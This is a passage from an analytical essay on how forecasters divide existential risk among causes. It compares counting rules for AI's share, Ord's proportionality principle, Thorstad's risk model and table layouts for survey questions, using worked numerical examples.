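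Suppose, though, that Ord's AI figure is ten times too high and his other figures are right. A falls to 1 and T to 7.7, so AI's published share drops from 60% to 13%. With f at 0.5, the but-for share is 56%. Changing the rule now moves AI's share by 43 points, compared with 20 points on Ord's original numbers. So if AI's own row is overestimated, the counting rule matters more. (If all the rows are too high by the same factor, AI's share doesn't change under either rule.)

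Uncertainty about the wording is also much easier to remove than uncertainty about the future. Evidence on existential risk will stay thin. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the systems people worry about. Collecting more forecasts helps only up to a point. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the tournament's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. But if half the forecasters count AI-made pandemics as AI risk and the other half don't, their median doesn't estimate the risk under either definition. Adding forecasters wouldn't fix this, but adding a sentence to the question that says whether to count those pandemics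 would.

### Whether decisions need shares at all

Under Ord's Principle of Proportionality, the world should divide its resources among risks according to their shares of total risk if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord offers no proof. Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the critique traced it to an article that presents it only as a conjecture. It also doubts that the risks are equally tractable, because scientists understand pathogens fairly well but nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

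The principle also gives AI a different budget under each counting rule. Of $100 million, AI would get $60 million under Ord's published figures and $80 million under a but-for share with f at 0.5, although the dangers are the same.

A funder needs to know how much each measure would lower total risk for its cost. In the invented forecast, a perfect filter on AI models would prevent the 2 points of misuse. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might prevent half of all disasters that need a pathogen, whether an AI or a person placed the order. Those disasters account for 4 points, so screening would also prevent 2. One measure belongs to AI policy and the other to biosecurity, but they would lower total risk equally, so the cheaper one should come first. Together they would prevent only 3 points, because they would stop some of the same plots.

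Elga and colleagues propose showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing a budget, each labelled with the estimated reduction in overall existential risk. This avoids categories, so no one would have to say whether an AI-designed plague is an AI risk. Here a funder would see a total risk of 6% with either measure alone and 5% with both.

Some useful measures don't belong in any single row of a table of risks. *A critique of The Precipice* recommends spending on resilience, such as supplies of food, medicine and shelter for the survivors of a disaster, whatever its cause. These would help after an AI-provoked nuclear war or a natural pandemic, though probably not after a takeover by an AI that remained hostile.

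The objection seems right about choosing between measures, but shares are still useful as upper limits. No method of keeping AI systems under control can remove more than the takeover-only share, and nothing done about AI can remove more than the gross but-for share. If the takeover-only share is 10%, a programme to control AI can't halve existential risk. Using a share as a limit requires knowing which rule produced it.

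There is also a simple model in which AI's share is exactly the right quantity. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century is worth the same amount v and carries the same risk r of ending everything. Surviving this century is then worth v/r on average, counting all the centuries that might follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction x raises the chance of survival by xr, so the gain is:

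xr × v/r = xv

If AI accounts for 60% of this century's risk, meaning that total risk would fall by 60% without it, removing AI risk for the century is worth 0.6v, whether the total is 1% or 17%. A higher total means there is more risk to remove, but also a shorter expected future afterwards, and these two effects cancel out. Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

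The cancellation depends on the risk staying the same in every later century. If AI is a single dangerous step and the world is much safer afterwards, as McAleese supposes, surviving it makes a very long future possible. The number of percentage points removed from the risk then matters as well as the share.

### Three ways of reporting the overlap

Estimators have used, or come close to using, three ways of handling disasters with several causes. One is to divide the future into scenarios that can't happen together, as *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* does. The probabilities can then be added without counting any disaster twice. But each disaster with several causes has to be assigned to a single scenario, and readers who prefer another rule can't reassign these mixed cases unless the estimator also publishes their probability, which the essay doesn't.

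Another is to record the cause and the instrument separately. For the invented forecaster, the table would look like this.

| Cause | Kills with a pathogen | Happens without a pathogen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| People using AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| People without AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The takeover-only figure is the total of the first row (5), the but-for figure is the total of the first two rows (7), and the instrument figure is the total of the column without a pathogen (4). The even split halves the 3 points in the first two rows of the pathogen column. RAND's 2024 assessment used a similar layout, charting unaligned AI separately from AI's effects on existing risks, but it gave no probabilities for AI. The table still needs a note on substitution, since some of the people using AI might have succeeded without it.

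The 2022 tournament used a third method, asking for the total separately. This total can include dangers that nobody listed, and a total well below the sum of the causes may indicate double-counting. But double-counting raises the sum and omissions lower it, so the sum can match the total even when there is a good deal of both. A separate total also can't show which causes overlap. It works best as a check on a cause-by-instrument table, provided that the same people fill in both.

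Filling in the table is the hardest task for forecasters. Five causes and five instruments make 25 cells, many of them with probabilities far below 1%. People's estimates of such small probabilities depend heavily on the question format. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member thought this effect was probably smaller for superforecasters and experts than for the public, but nobody had measured it. People also drop out of long questionnaires. In the discussion of the tournament's results, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast.

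A shorter form could keep the existing rows and add one question to each about how much of that risk would remain if AI stopped improving today. The answers would give f for every row, and five rows would need ten numbers instead of 25. Forecasters would still have to say which disasters they had already counted under AI.
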